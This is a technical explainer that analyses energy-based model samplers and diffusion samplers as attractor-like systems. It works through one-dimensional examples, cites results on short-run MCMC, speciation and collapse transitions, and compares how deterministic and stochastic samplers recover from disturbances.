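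It is not obvious which configurations Flint's target set should contain for a noisy sampler. It cannot be the energy minimum alone, because the sampler may practically never come near it. For example, suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image (32 × 32 pixels) has the energy x²/2. At temperature 1, the state's distance from the minimum is then about 55 units, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

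The stationary distribution is not a good choice either, because too many processes converge to one. Repeatedly shuffling a pack of cards leads to the same distribution from any starting order, even if someone rearranges the pack halfway through. But every order is equally probable in that distribution, so the pack does not move towards any small set of orders.

A sensible target set is the region that holds nearly all of the stationary probability. For x²/2, 99% of it lies within about 2.6√T of 0. A chain enters this region from any starting point, spends almost all its time there, and returns after a push. Flint's definition only requires a tendency, so it allows brief excursions. If the temperature is high enough, however, the region is as wide as the set of starting states and the system fails the second test.

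If the landscape has several valleys, the answer also depends on how long the chain runs. The typical time to escape a valley grows roughly as exp(barrier height/T), so at temperature 1, escaping over a barrier of 20 takes about 500 million times longer than with no barrier. In practice, a chain may never leave the first valley it enters, and that valley then acts as its target set.

The data points don't have to be minima of the learned energy. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) illustrates training with a landscape whose local minima end up at the data. This picture suits a few isolated patterns, but the perfectly trained model with k = 1 has a single minimum at 0 with the data spread around it, so without the noise, descent would take every data point to 0.

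### Contrastive divergence and replay buffers

Every weight update needs samples from the current model, and running Markov chains to convergence each time would take far too long. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) notes that after any finite time, the chains' distribution still differs from the model's. Training methods therefore use short chains with starting points chosen to reduce this difference.

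Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each chain at a training example and runs it for a few steps. If a chain moves away from the data, the update raises the energy where the chain went.

Persistent methods instead continue chains from earlier training updates, keeping the saved states in a replay buffer. The image model in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) keeps 16,000 states in its buffer. Each new chain starts from one of them with probability 0.99 and otherwise from noise, then runs for 40 steps. Well into training, a saved state has been through about 4,000 steps on average, although the weights and the requested image class have changed many times during those steps.

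Starting near the data can make training collapse if the sampling noise is too small, as Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, means sampling by repeated random steps.) With little noise, a chain that starts at a training image goes downhill, so it always ends at a lower energy than the data. Each training update then makes the slope shallower, until the energy is the same everywhere.

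### Short runs that pass through the data

In the same group's companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) deliberately gave up on convergence. They started every chain from fresh noise, ran it for a fixed number of steps between 5 and 100, and updated the weights as if the results were proper samples. They describe the outcome as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but it produced realistic images. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. With 100 steps on photographs of faces, the method reached an FID of 23.0, compared with 32.7 for a standard generative adversarial network.

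The one-weight model shows how this is possible. Suppose the chains start from noise with a standard deviation of 10, the data still has a standard deviation of 1, and each chain runs for 100 steps of pure descent. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηk. Training increases k until the samples match the data, which happens when (1 − ηk)¹⁰⁰ = 0.1. The standard deviation is then 3.2 after 50 steps, exactly 1 after 100, 0.1 after 200 and 0.01 after 300. The chains match the data at step 100 only because training fitted k to that number of steps, and they continue toward 0 afterward.

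Adding Langevin noise does not solve the problem if the runs are too short. With η = 0.001 and T = 1, training with 100-step runs stops at k ≈ 23 instead of 1. If the runs continue at that k, their variance settles at 0.044, far below the data's variance of 1. With 5,000-step runs, training would find k to within 1%.

Nijkamp and colleagues' measurements on small colour photographs show the same adjustment of speed to run length. The last column multiplies the number of steps by the average size of the energy gradient along the chain:

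| Steps in training | FID | Average gradient | Steps × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213 | 7.78 | 39 |
| 10 | 183 | 3.85 | 39 |
| 25 | 92 | 1.76 | 44 |
| 50 | 68 | 0.97 | 49 |
| 75 | 65 | 0.65 | 49 |
| 100 | 64 | 0.49 | 49 |

When the run is 20 times longer, the gradient is about 16 times weaker, so the total distance downhill changes little. In the table, the extra steps appear to improve the images more than they do, because the shorter runs also used training images with more added noise. With the same amount of added noise as the 25-step run, the 100-step run scored 83, not much better than the 25-step run's 92.

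In another experiment, Nijkamp and colleagues blended two starting noise images in varying proportions and ran the sampler on each blend. The resulting faces changed smoothly from one to the other. A memory network with separate basins would jump from one stored pattern to another at some point, and a fully converged sampler's output would not depend on its starting state. The short-run sampler behaves more like a fixed mapping from noise to images. Nijkamp and colleagues use it that way and discard the energy model as a description of the data.

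### What happens in longer runs

*On the Anatomy* reports that longer chains produced oversaturated, unrealistic images with much lower energy than the data in every earlier model of this kind that Nijkamp and colleagues tested. They also started chains at real photographs of flowers, using a model trained with 100-step runs from noise. The chains left the photographs and ended at oversaturated images, which is the most direct evidence that the data are not an attractor in such models.

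A sampler that has not converged can therefore look convincing. Training compares data with samples only at the end of the fixed run, so nothing corrects the landscape beyond that point. Nijkamp and colleagues found that the energies of data and samples can balance and training can remain stable even if the chains never converge.

The group then trained what they believe were the first convolutional energy models whose long runs stayed realistic. This took several changes together:

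- Each update ran the chains for 500 steps instead of 100.
- The chains were persistent. The group started 10,000 images from noise and continued 100 of them at each update.
- Every step included noise, with a standard deviation of 0.015 for pixel values between −1 and 1. This roughly matches how much the data vary in their most tightly constrained direction.
- Plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate replaced Adam, a popular optimizer that seemed to interfere with learning a realistic long-run state.

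Starting from fresh noise at every update also worked, but only with about 20,000 steps per chain. The amount of noise added during sampling matters because the energy gradient has to balance it. Without that noise, training can adjust the gradient to cover the distance from the starting noise to the data in the available steps, as in the one-weight example. With enough noise and long enough runs, the samples match the data only if the energy valleys have the right width.

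Nijkamp and colleagues also mapped the basins of these models. They took pairs of low-energy flower images and tested whether a chain could travel from one to the other with the help of an extra pull. The resulting groups of images corresponded to recognizable concepts. However, even the long runs only approximate the stationary distribution, because chains rarely cross between distant basins.

### Energy Matching and other recent models

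Later work has looked for ways to make samples reach the data and stay there with less computation. *Energy Matching* (Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues, 2025) trains a single energy function to do both. Far from the data, the function's slope moves noise towards images along nearly straight paths. Near the data, the function forms valleys that keep samples close while Langevin noise moves them around.

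The first phase of training pairs noise samples with training images to minimize the total distance between partners. It then trains the downhill direction at points along the line connecting each pair to match the displacement from the noise to the image. Following this direction, a sample should reach the data after one unit of time, or 100 steps of 0.01. The second phase continues this training and adds the contrastive gradient, with half of the chains starting from real images and half from noise. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the first phase took 145,000 updates and the second took 2,000.

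Sampling starts without noise. After about one unit of time, the temperature is at its full value, and the chain continues as ordinary Langevin sampling. The energy function takes no time input, but the timing of the noise is part of the sampling procedure.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, image quality after the first phase alone fell sharply once sampling continued past time 1. Balcerak and colleagues explain that without a valley near the data, the samples keep drifting. After the second phase, quality levelled off by time 3.25, or 325 steps. The FID was 3.34, compared with 8.61 for the best earlier energy-only model in their comparison.

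This is good evidence that the samples stay near the data for a while after they arrive, but it is not conclusive, because FID describes a whole population and could stay level while individual images change completely. Running for 325 steps is also a modest extension of the 200 steps used in training. Balcerak and colleagues note that convergence to the equilibrium distribution is guaranteed only as the sampling time goes to infinity.

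Other methods avoid fitting an explicit energy. *Equilibrium Matching* (2025), for example, learns a gradient field for which the data should be an equilibrium.

Lee and colleagues (2026) return to contrastive training on a much larger scale. Their model generates 256 × 256 images of a requested class by running Langevin-style updates on a compressed version of the image. The step size is 500 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, whereas the Langevin formula at temperature 1 would require a standard deviation of about 32 for that step size. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the step size and noise separately biases the sampler.

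They trained the model with 40-step runs and then varied the number of steps when generating images. FID was 7.63 at 40 steps, 3.82 at 60 and 4.72 at 80. Over the same range, precision (roughly, the share of generated images that look like real ones) rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while recall (roughly, the share of the real images' variety that the generated images cover) fell from 0.65 to 0.51. Even after 120 steps, the example images were sharp and typical of their class.

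Running past the training length therefore no longer ruins the images, as it did in the older models. But the samples still do not settle into the data distribution. They come closest at about 60 steps, then concentrate on the most typical images. Lee and colleagues present this as a useful way for users to trade diversity for sharpness. For Flint's third test, this means the target set of the longer runs is narrower than the data.

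### Which models pass the four tests

If a sampler's energy function and noise level stay fixed, a disturbed image is just another starting image, as in a Hopfield network. Where the sampler goes if left running therefore matters most.

If the target set is realistic images, the models Nijkamp and colleagues trained with persistent chains and tuned noise have the strongest case for passing. They are weakest on the first test. The group reports that runs from fresh noise tend to produce images that look alike, so the evidence for stable, varied images comes mainly from chains that started near the data. Energy Matching starts from noise and passes on CIFAR-10 over the run lengths tested, though much longer runs could still drift. Lee and colleagues' model passes if the target set is recognizable images of the requested class, but not if the set must include the full variety of the data.

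The short-run models only appear to pass when the target set is realistic images. They reach such images from a broad set of starting states but do not stay there if sampling continues. They may well pass if the target set is instead the oversaturated images where their long runs end up, even though nobody wanted those images. An overloaded Hopfield network passes in the same way when the target set is its unwanted minima.

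One could try to keep the intended target by counting the stopping rule as part of the system. A state would then consist of an image and a step number, and the target set would be realistic images at step 100. This makes the third test easy to pass but the fourth much harder. In the one-weight example with pure descent, a push of 10 units at step 60 still leaves the sample 4 units off course at step 100, which is four times the standard deviation of the data. More steps would remove the error, but they would also carry the sample past the data.

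## Diffusion samplers and the path from noise to data

Samples from a short-run energy model pass through the data because the landscape stays fixed and nothing stops them there. A diffusion sampler uses a different landscape for each noise level, moves through them on a preset schedule, and stops when the noise reaches zero or close to it.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The forward process takes a training image and adds Gaussian noise a little at a time until nothing recognizable is left. At noise level σ, a clean image y has become

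x = y + σε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel. Nothing in this process is learned.

Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, which keeps the overall variance constant. *The Geometry of Noise* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar, 2026) covers both versions with the formula a·y + b·ε. Dividing by a gives the simpler form above with σ = b/a, so the versions differ only in scale.

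To reverse the process, researchers train a denoiser D(x, σ), a network that takes a noisy image and its noise level and outputs an estimate of the clean image. Each training update has four steps:

1. Take a training image y.
2. Pick a noise level σ at random.
3. Add noise to get x = y + σε.
4. Change the weights to reduce the squared error |D(x, σ) − y|².

Dieleman explains in *Perspectives on diffusion* that training with a single noise level does not work well in practice. Low noise makes it hard to learn the right direction far from the data, where a sampler starts, while high noise causes the network to learn a badly distorted version of the data. Training therefore covers the whole range of noise levels.

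A diffusion model's denoiser learns from individual steps without running the sampler, whereas energy-based models needed chains of samples for every training update. The denoiser's loss does not measure where a full sampling run ends.

The denoiser that minimizes squared error outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x, weighted by their probability given x. At high noise, almost any image could have produced x, so this average is blurry. One pass from pure noise therefore cannot produce a sharp image, and a sampler has to take many steps.

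### Tweedie's formula

Write p_σ(x) for the probability density of noisy images at level σ. Tweedie's formula links the ideal denoiser to the score of this density:

∇log p_σ(x) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

If only one clean image y existed, the density would be proportional to exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), and the gradient of its logarithm would be (y − x)/σ². With many clean images, the gradient is the average of (y − x)/σ² over all of them, weighted by how probable each is given x. The weighted average of y is D(x, σ), so the gradient is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², which is the formula.

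Probability therefore rises fastest in the direction from the noisy image to its denoised estimate. The normalizing constant Z drops out, because multiplying a density by a constant does not change the gradient of its logarithm. The formula is exact for the ideal denoiser and approximate for a trained one.

### Two ways to sample

Both samplers start from pure noise at a large σ and lower it step by step along the noise schedule. Write δ for the amount by which σ² falls in one step and ξ for fresh Gaussian noise. The stochastic sampler computes

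x_new = x + δ∇log p_σ(x) + √δ ξ

and the deterministic sampler computes

x_new = x + (δ/2)∇log p_σ(x)

As the step size approaches zero, the stochastic rule becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and the deterministic rule becomes an ordinary differential equation (ODE), called the probability flow ODE. Dieleman stresses that the same trained network can be used for both, and that both give the same distribution of states at every noise level even though their individual paths differ.

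A dataset with a single point at 0 shows why the factor of ½ is needed. The score is −x/σ², and the variance of the states has to fall from σ² to σ² − δ in one step. In the stochastic sampler, the pull towards 0 removes about 2δ of variance and the noise adds δ back. The deterministic sampler adds no noise, so it needs only half the pull.

By Tweedie's formula, whenever σ falls by 1%, the deterministic sampler moves the state 1% of the way towards the denoiser's current estimate. The stochastic sampler moves it 2% of the way and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14σ.

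### Two data points

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, begin with a dataset of two equally common numbers, +1 and −1. Given a noisy value x, the odds that it came from +1 and not −1 are exp(2x/σ²) to 1. The weighted average of the two numbers is then

D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

At σ = 2, a state of x = 1 has a 62% chance of having come from +1, and the ideal denoiser outputs 0.24, far from either data point. At σ = 0.5, the same state almost certainly came from +1, and the denoiser outputs 0.9993.

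The landscape at a fixed noise level is the negative logarithm of the density:

−log p_σ(x) = x²/2σ² − log cosh(x/σ²) + constant

The landscape's curvature at x = 0, halfway between the data points, is (σ² − 1)/σ⁴. When σ is above 1, the curvature is positive and the landscape has a single valley, with its bottom at 0. When σ is below 1, the curvature is negative and 0 becomes a hilltop with a valley on each side. The valley bottoms are at about ±0.70 when σ is 0.9 and ±0.999 when σ is 0.5.

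In the stochastic sampler, a state has committed to an endpoint if fresh noise is unlikely to take it to the other one. One way to test this is to stop a run at some noise level, copy the state, and finish both copies with independent noise. Chance agreement is 50%. With the ideal denoiser, the two copies end at the same data point about 60% of the time when copied at σ = 2, 77.5% at σ = 1 and 97% at σ = 0.5. The change is gradual because the new valleys are shallow at first. The hill between them, measured in −log p, is only 0.03 high at σ = 0.9, but it reaches 1.3 at σ = 0.5 and 4.9 at σ = 0.3.

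Raya and Ambrogioni call the split spontaneous symmetry breaking, a term from physics. A cooling magnet has no preferred direction, yet it ends up pointing one way. Likewise, the landscape is symmetric between +1 and −1, but each run ends at one of them. They argue that the endpoint depends almost entirely on the noise around the critical time, since the state returns to the midpoint after earlier fluctuations and to the nearest valley after later ones.

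Their critical point for the same two numbers corresponds to σ ≈ 1.19 instead of 1, because their landscape also includes the shrinking of the image in the forward process. The exact moment of the split therefore depends partly on the choice of landscape. The copying test avoids this problem because it depends only on where runs end.

The deterministic sampler behaves differently. A start at exactly 0 stays at 0, and because two paths of an ODE cannot cross, every positive start must end at +1 and every negative start at −1. The starting noise settles the endpoint long before the landscape splits. With very small steps and the ideal denoiser, four starts at σ = 10 move as follows:

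| Noise level σ | Start at −0.1 | Start at 0.1 | Start at 5 | Start at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | −0.016 | 0.016 | 0.79 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | −0.976 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 1.005 |

The split still affects these paths. The two paths that start nearest to 0 move closer together until σ = 1, then move apart and end at opposite data points.

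### The same landscape as an associative memory

The tanh function has already appeared in the two-number Hopfield network, whose update was tanh(βx) and which switched from blending to recall when β passed 1. Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, showed that this is a general match. For a finite set of stored patterns y, multiply the landscape by σ², which does not move its valleys. Apart from constants, the result is

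−σ² log Σ exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²)

where the sum runs over the patterns. Now expand |x − y|² into |x|² − 2x·y + |y|². If all the patterns have the same length, |y|² is a constant, and what remains is

½|x|² − σ² log Σ exp(x·y/σ²)

This is the log-sum-exp energy of a dense associative memory with inverse temperature β = 1/σ². The ideal denoiser outputs a softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns, which is exactly one update of that memory network. Repeatedly replacing the state with the denoiser's output at fixed σ would therefore be the same as running a continuous Hopfield network.

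Ambrogioni also extends the match to a broad class of other noise processes and to patterns of unequal length, but only in the limit of very low noise. He notes that a Hopfield network keeps β fixed, whereas a diffusion sampler raises it without limit as the noise falls, and that the stochastic sampler also adds randomness. He argues that these two differences cancel, because the randomness fades as β grows and the sampler then converges to the same patterns.

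Ambrogioni treats associative memory as a special case of diffusion. Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2023), in *Memory in Plain Sight*, use the same equation to treat a diffusion model as an unusual associative memory. A Lyapunov function, the general name for an energy like the one in Hopfield's proof, usually guarantees that an associative memory is stable. In their interpretation, a diffusion model lacks this guarantee and relies on a carefully chosen schedule instead.

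The equation supports neither interpretation over the other, and it applies only to an ideal denoiser for a finite list of patterns. A trained network outputs a direction, and there may be no energy function whose gradient matches it. Hoover and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers constrained the network's output to be the gradient of an energy function and found that this did not reduce image quality. This suggests that omitting the energy function is a design choice rather than a requirement of diffusion.

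### Committing to a class

With many data points in many dimensions, the state can commit in stages. Raya and Ambrogioni considered any finite dataset whose points average to zero and all have the same length. The average is then a fixed point at every noise level. It is stable when the noise is high, but they prove that it becomes unstable in at least one direction as the noise falls.

For the plain landscape −log p_σ, the critical noise level is easy to calculate. The curvature at the average, along some direction, is

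1/σ² − v/σ⁴

where v is the variance of the data in that direction. It turns negative when σ² falls below v. The average therefore becomes unstable first in the direction in which the data vary most, once σ² drops to the variance in that direction, Λ. In the two-point example Λ is 1, which gives σ = 1 again.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, arrived at nearly the same condition by studying data with two distinct classes. They use a forward process that shrinks the image by a factor of e^(−t) after time t, and they place the transition at

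Λe^(−2t) = 1

For large Λ this is almost the same as σ² = Λ. They call the transition speciation, by analogy with evolution. A run can end in either class until the transition, after which it stays in one class and fills in the features that members of that class share.

The formula gives the time of speciation only if the data has separate classes, which a large Λ does not guarantee. A single elongated bell-shaped cloud of data can have a very large variance in one direction, yet its landscape has only one valley at every noise level.

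Biroli and colleagues tested the prediction with the copying experiment. In simulated data with two Gaussian classes, the curves for different dimensions crossed where the copies agreed about 77.5% of the time. The two-point example gives the same figure at σ = 1, because only the position along the line between the class centres affects which class is chosen.

They then trained diffusion networks on five image datasets with two classes each, such as pandas and seashores, and used a separate classifier to label the generated images. Λ ranged from 3.05 for tiny ImageNet pictures to 60.5 for larger photographs from the LSUN dataset, so the predicted times ranged from 0.56 to 2.05. Agreement between the copies rose from 50% to nearly 100% around the predicted time in every dataset. This is good evidence for the formula, since the networks were trained in the usual way and the prediction had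 no adjustable parameters.

Raya and Ambrogioni tested the idea on models with 1,000 noise steps by starting the sampling later and later, each time from ordinary Gaussian noise. Image quality stayed roughly constant, and in some cases improved, until the start passed a certain point, after which quality fell sharply. Starting late also helps samplers that take only a few steps. It improved the FID of a five-step deterministic sampler on CIFAR-10 from 44.6 to 26.4.

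These results are consistent with the theory but do not distinguish it from alternatives. Heavily noised images are close to Gaussian whatever the landscape looks like, so replacing them with Gaussian noise should do little harm. The results also do not show that the early state is irrelevant to a particular image, since in the deterministic sampler that state fully determines the final image.

### Committing to one training example

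If the denoiser is ideal for a finite training set, a later transition fixes which training example the run will end at. Biroli and colleagues call this transition collapse and explain it by comparing volumes. The noisy versions of each training example form a ball around it. When the noise is high, these balls overlap and together fill the region that noisy versions of all possible data would occupy. As the noise falls, the balls separate, and a state inside one of them can move only towards the example at that ball's centre.

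Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with variance s² in every direction. Noise widens the true cloud to variance s² + σ², so its typical volume is proportional to (s² + σ²)^(d/2). The n balls have a total volume proportional to n(σ²)^(d/2). The two are equal when

σ² = s² / (n^(2/d) − 1)

which is their collapse formula, rewritten in terms of σ.

The formula implies that even large datasets are too small to prevent early collapse. For a dataset the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, with 50,000 examples of 3,072 values each, n^(2/d) is only 1.007. Collapse then happens when σ is about 12 times the spread within a class and the state is still almost entirely noise. Delaying it until σ is a tenth of that spread would take about 10³⁰⁷⁹ examples. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, so the true requirement is lower, but under the formula it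 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

To observe collapse, Biroli and colleagues had to use very small training sets, with 2,000 images for ImageNet and 200 for LSUN, because with more images the network could not represent the ideal score at low noise. They estimated the collapse time by copying runs and checking whether both copies reached the same training image, and separately by recording when a run's nearest training image last changed. The two estimates agreed well with each other and with the theory, which confirms the theory for networks that come close to the ideal denoiser. Ordinary image generators avoid collapse by learning a smoother score from much larger datasets.

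*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same two transitions, with the same criteria, in models whose states are discrete. The timing of speciation, when a sample commits to a class, can depend on the sampler's design, including its noise process, as well as on the data. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that when a model generates two linked kinds of data, the strength of the link shifts the speciation time. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) adds a rotating component to the drift, which can make speciation happen earlier in the run but doesn't change the collapse criterion.

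Biroli and colleagues argue that their criteria also apply to deterministic samplers, because deterministic and stochastic samplers pass through the same distributions. But the copying test does not work for deterministic samplers, since identical copies stay identical. For these samplers, speciation is the time when paths leading to different classes separate, although the starting point of each path already determines where it ends.

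### Why "attractor" applies only loosely

A Hopfield network applies the same rule until it settles, but a diffusion sampler's rule changes at every step. In the two-point example, the only valley at σ = 2 is at 0, so a sampler that stayed at that noise level and moved downhill would converge to 0, which is not in the dataset. The sampler reaches +1 or −1 only because the schedule changes the landscape before the state settles at 0.

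The schedule also determines when the run ends. The final image stops changing only because the updates stop, whereas a stored pattern in a Hopfield network stays the same as updates continue. Hoover and colleagues therefore call the final image a "contrived fixed point".

A Hopfield network also differs from the deterministic diffusion sampler in that it takes many starting states to exactly the same pattern, so the starting state can't be recovered from the final one. The sampler is an invertible map. Dieleman points out that running its ODE in reverse takes an image back to the noise it came from, so people can edit the noise and generate a modified image.

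An invertible process can still have attractors. Continuous descent into a valley is invertible, for example, because two states can keep getting closer without ever meeting. The criterion is whether the gap between them shrinks to zero, and in the two-point example it does. The trajectories that start at 5 and 10 are 0.08 apart when σ is 0.1 and 0.008 apart when σ is 0.01, so +1 behaves much like an attractor in the limit.

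If the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, instead of sitting at two points, the deterministic sampler scales every state in proportion to √(1 + σ²). States that start at 5 and 10 when σ = 10 end at 0.50 and 1.00. The gap between them shrinks tenfold and then stops shrinking, so no endpoint attracts nearby states.

Data in many dimensions can combine both behaviours. If the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, the same run shrinks differences in that direction a thousandfold. The sampler removes most of the noise in directions where the data hardly vary and keeps much more where they vary a lot. It pulls the state strongly towards the set of plausible data but only weakly towards any particular member.

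This set is the natural choice of target set in Flint's sense, and it can be very small compared with the basin even if no two starting points reach the same endpoint. Shrinking a region tenfold in each of 3,072 directions reduces its volume by a factor of 10³⁰⁷².

In the stochastic sampler, fresh noise replaces most of the information about the starting state. With the bell-curve data, a start of 5 leads to endpoints with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of almost 1, close to those of the data as a whole. A starting state has only some probability of reaching each destination, so the sampler's "basins" are a matter of degree.

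Flint's definition sets no deadline for reaching the target. In *The ground of optimization*, the square-root program recovers from an overwritten estimate "given time to fully converge", which may take extra iterations. A finite-time version of the definition would ask only whether the state is in the target set when the run ends. A well-trained diffusion sampler passes the first three tests under this version, since it takes nearly any sample of noise to plausible data by its last step.

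The fixed number of steps makes the fourth test harder to pass. The square-root program can take those extra iterations, but a diffusion sampler on a fixed schedule keeps lowering the noise level at the same rate even after something disturbs the image, so it has only the remaining steps to correct the error.

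## What happens when a sampler is disturbed mid-run

If the data follow a bell curve, a short calculation gives exactly how much of a disturbance the remaining steps remove. The amount depends on the disturbance's direction and timing, and on what counts as the target.

### A case with an exact solution

Suppose the data have mean 0 and standard deviation s in some direction. At noise level σ, the noisy data have variance s² + σ², so the score is −x/(s² + σ²). If σ² falls by δ in one small step, the deterministic sampler multiplies x by

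1 − δ/(2(s² + σ²))

The quantity √(s² + σ²) shrinks by the same factor, so the state stays in proportion to it, as in the earlier example with s = 1. So does the gap between a disturbed run and an undisturbed one. If someone pushes the state at noise level σ, the share of the push left at the end is

s / √(s² + σ²)

The stochastic sampler's drift is twice as strong as the deterministic sampler's, so if the disturbed and undisturbed runs receive the same random noise, the fraction of the disturbance that remains is the square of the deterministic fraction, or s²/(s² + σ²).

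| Noise level at the push | s = 1, deterministic | s = 1, stochastic | s = 0.01, deterministic | s = 0.01, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 99% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 50% |

Plausible images form something like a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. In the table, s = 1 stands for a push along this surface, such as from one face to a slightly older one, and s = 0.01 stands for a push off it, such as towards the same face covered in grain.

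If the target is the whole surface, both samplers recover from pushes that come early enough. A push off the surface almost vanishes when σ is much larger than s, and a push along the surface only leads to another plausible image. If the target is the one image the run was heading for, the deterministic sampler fails to recover, because it keeps most of any push along the surface once σ has fallen to about s. The stochastic sampler has no single image to return to unless its random noise is fixed in advance, and even then half of a push at σ = 1 remains.

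For both targets, how much of a push remains in the final sample depends on when it happens. Most of a push off the surface at σ = 0.01 remains after the deterministic sampler finishes, and all of a push made after the last step remains.

The result is different when the data are separate points, because s is 0 in every direction around each point. In the two-number dataset, a push changes where a deterministic run ends only if it moves the state across 0. The run ends at a data point either way, so a sampler that has memorized its training set recovers from a push much as a Hopfield network does.

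### What randomness adds

The deterministic sampler shrinks a push only as fast as it shrinks the spread of the distribution. If a push moves the state three standard deviations of the current noisy data away from where it should be, the final sample is off by three standard deviations of the clean data. In a direction where the clean data vary little, this is a tiny distance, but the sample is still just as improbable.

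Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *The Blessing of Randomness*. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between the distributions of disturbed and undisturbed runs. After the disturbance, the gap stays constant under the deterministic sampler but keeps falling under the stochastic one. It falls faster when the scores of the two distributions differ more.

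In the bell-curve example with s = 1, a push of 3 units at σ = 1 creates a divergence of 2.25. The deterministic sampler leaves it at 2.25, while the stochastic sampler halves it to 1.125 by the end of the run. If the push comes at σ = 0.1, the stochastic sampler reduces the divergence by only 1%.

As s approaches 0, the distance to the surface shrinks to zero while the divergence stays constant, so a disturbed deterministic run may still end in an image with no visible damage. The theorem favours the stochastic sampler but does not show that the deterministic one fails the fourth test.

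Image editing provides practical evidence because editing programs disturb a run on purpose. They typically add noise to a photograph up to an intermediate level, change the noisy version, and let the sampler finish. In inpainting, which fills in a missing region, the program overwrites the known part with a noised copy of the original at every step, so the sampler has to adjust to a new disturbance each time.

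Nie and colleagues ran both samplers on this task with the same text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The stochastic sampler scored better with 25, 50 and 100 steps, and its 25-step results beat the deterministic sampler's 100-step results. Deterministic samplers often do better in ordinary generation with so few steps, so the disturbance seems to have reversed the usual order. But some differences were small. On one measure of perceptual error with large missing regions, the stochastic sampler scored 0.351 and the deterministic one 0.363.

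The group also built a tool for dragging part of a picture elsewhere. It copies a square of noisy pixels from one point to another, amplifies them by 10%, partly replaces the original square with fresh noise, and lets the sampler turn the result into a coherent image. Six participants compared edited versions of 100 images and preferred the stochastic version to the deterministic one. The tool replays noise computed from the original photograph instead of drawing new noise, which helps keep the rest of the picture intact. Nie and colleagues prove that the gap still shrinks with replayed noise, but they have no formula for how fast it shrinks.

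These experiments support the claim that a disturbed sampler returns to the set of plausible images. They do not test whether it returns to the original image. In editing, returning to the original would be a failure, because the user wants to keep the change.

### When the noise level is wrong

The theory so far assumes an exact score, but a trained network may respond badly to a disturbed state. Suppose we add fresh noise with standard deviation 0.5 to a state at σ = 0.5. The total noise now has a standard deviation of about 0.71, but the schedule still gives the network a value of 0.5. During training, the given noise level always matched the noise in the image, so the network never learned to handle a mismatch.

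*Equilibrium Forcing* (2026) measures the cost of such a mismatch in Flow Matching, a close relative of diffusion. Flow Matching mixes a clean image y with noise ε to give

x = (1 − σ)y + σε

so σ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for clean data. The network predicts the velocity ε − y, and the sampler moves in the opposite direction.

The researchers added a known amount of noise to clips from the video game Minecraft, then gave the network a noise level σ that was up to 0.07 too high or too low. The network's error rose steadily as the stated level moved away from the true one. This indicates that the network used the stated level rather than estimating the noise from the frames alone.

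Mismatches between actual and scheduled noise also arise without outside interference. The researchers trained a separate small network to estimate how much noise a frame contains and used it to check a Flow Matching model as it generated 275 frames of video, starting from 25 real ones. The gap between the estimated and scheduled noise levels grew as the video went on. Many frames still contained noise when the schedule reached zero, and the model then used those frames as context for later ones.

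*Equilibrium Forcing* calls this kind of sampling open loop, a control engineering term for a process that does not adjust to measurements of its own state. The researchers closed the loop by giving the Flow Matching network the estimated noise level instead of the scheduled one. Fréchet video distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, improved from 103.6 to 94.5.

The difference was far larger with an accelerated sampler, whose momentum takes it to noise levels that differ from the schedule. FVD was 1,046 when the network received the scheduled noise level and 81 when it received the estimated one. The weights were the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that the wrong noise level caused most of the failure.

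Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, found another departure from the theory. They studied conditional models, which generate an output to match a given input, such as a text prompt. They took a model's own finished outputs and added noise to them, which gives the distributions an ideal sampler would pass through on its way to those outputs. Their measure, schedule deviation, is the rate at which the learned sampler leaves this ideal path:

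SD(t) = ∫ |∂p_learned/∂t − ∂p_ideal/∂t| dx

Both densities start from the ideal distribution at time t. The sum of SD(t) over the whole run is an upper bound on how far apart the actual and ideal distributions are, on average, during that run.

Pfrommer and colleagues found schedule deviation in models of handwritten digits, clothing images and paths through a maze. Larger networks reduced it slightly, with diminishing returns, and more training data sometimes increased it. Where schedule deviation was high, the stochastic and deterministic samplers tended to produce different outputs, although in theory they should give the same distribution. Results for a larger model of celebrity faces were noisier and less conclusive.

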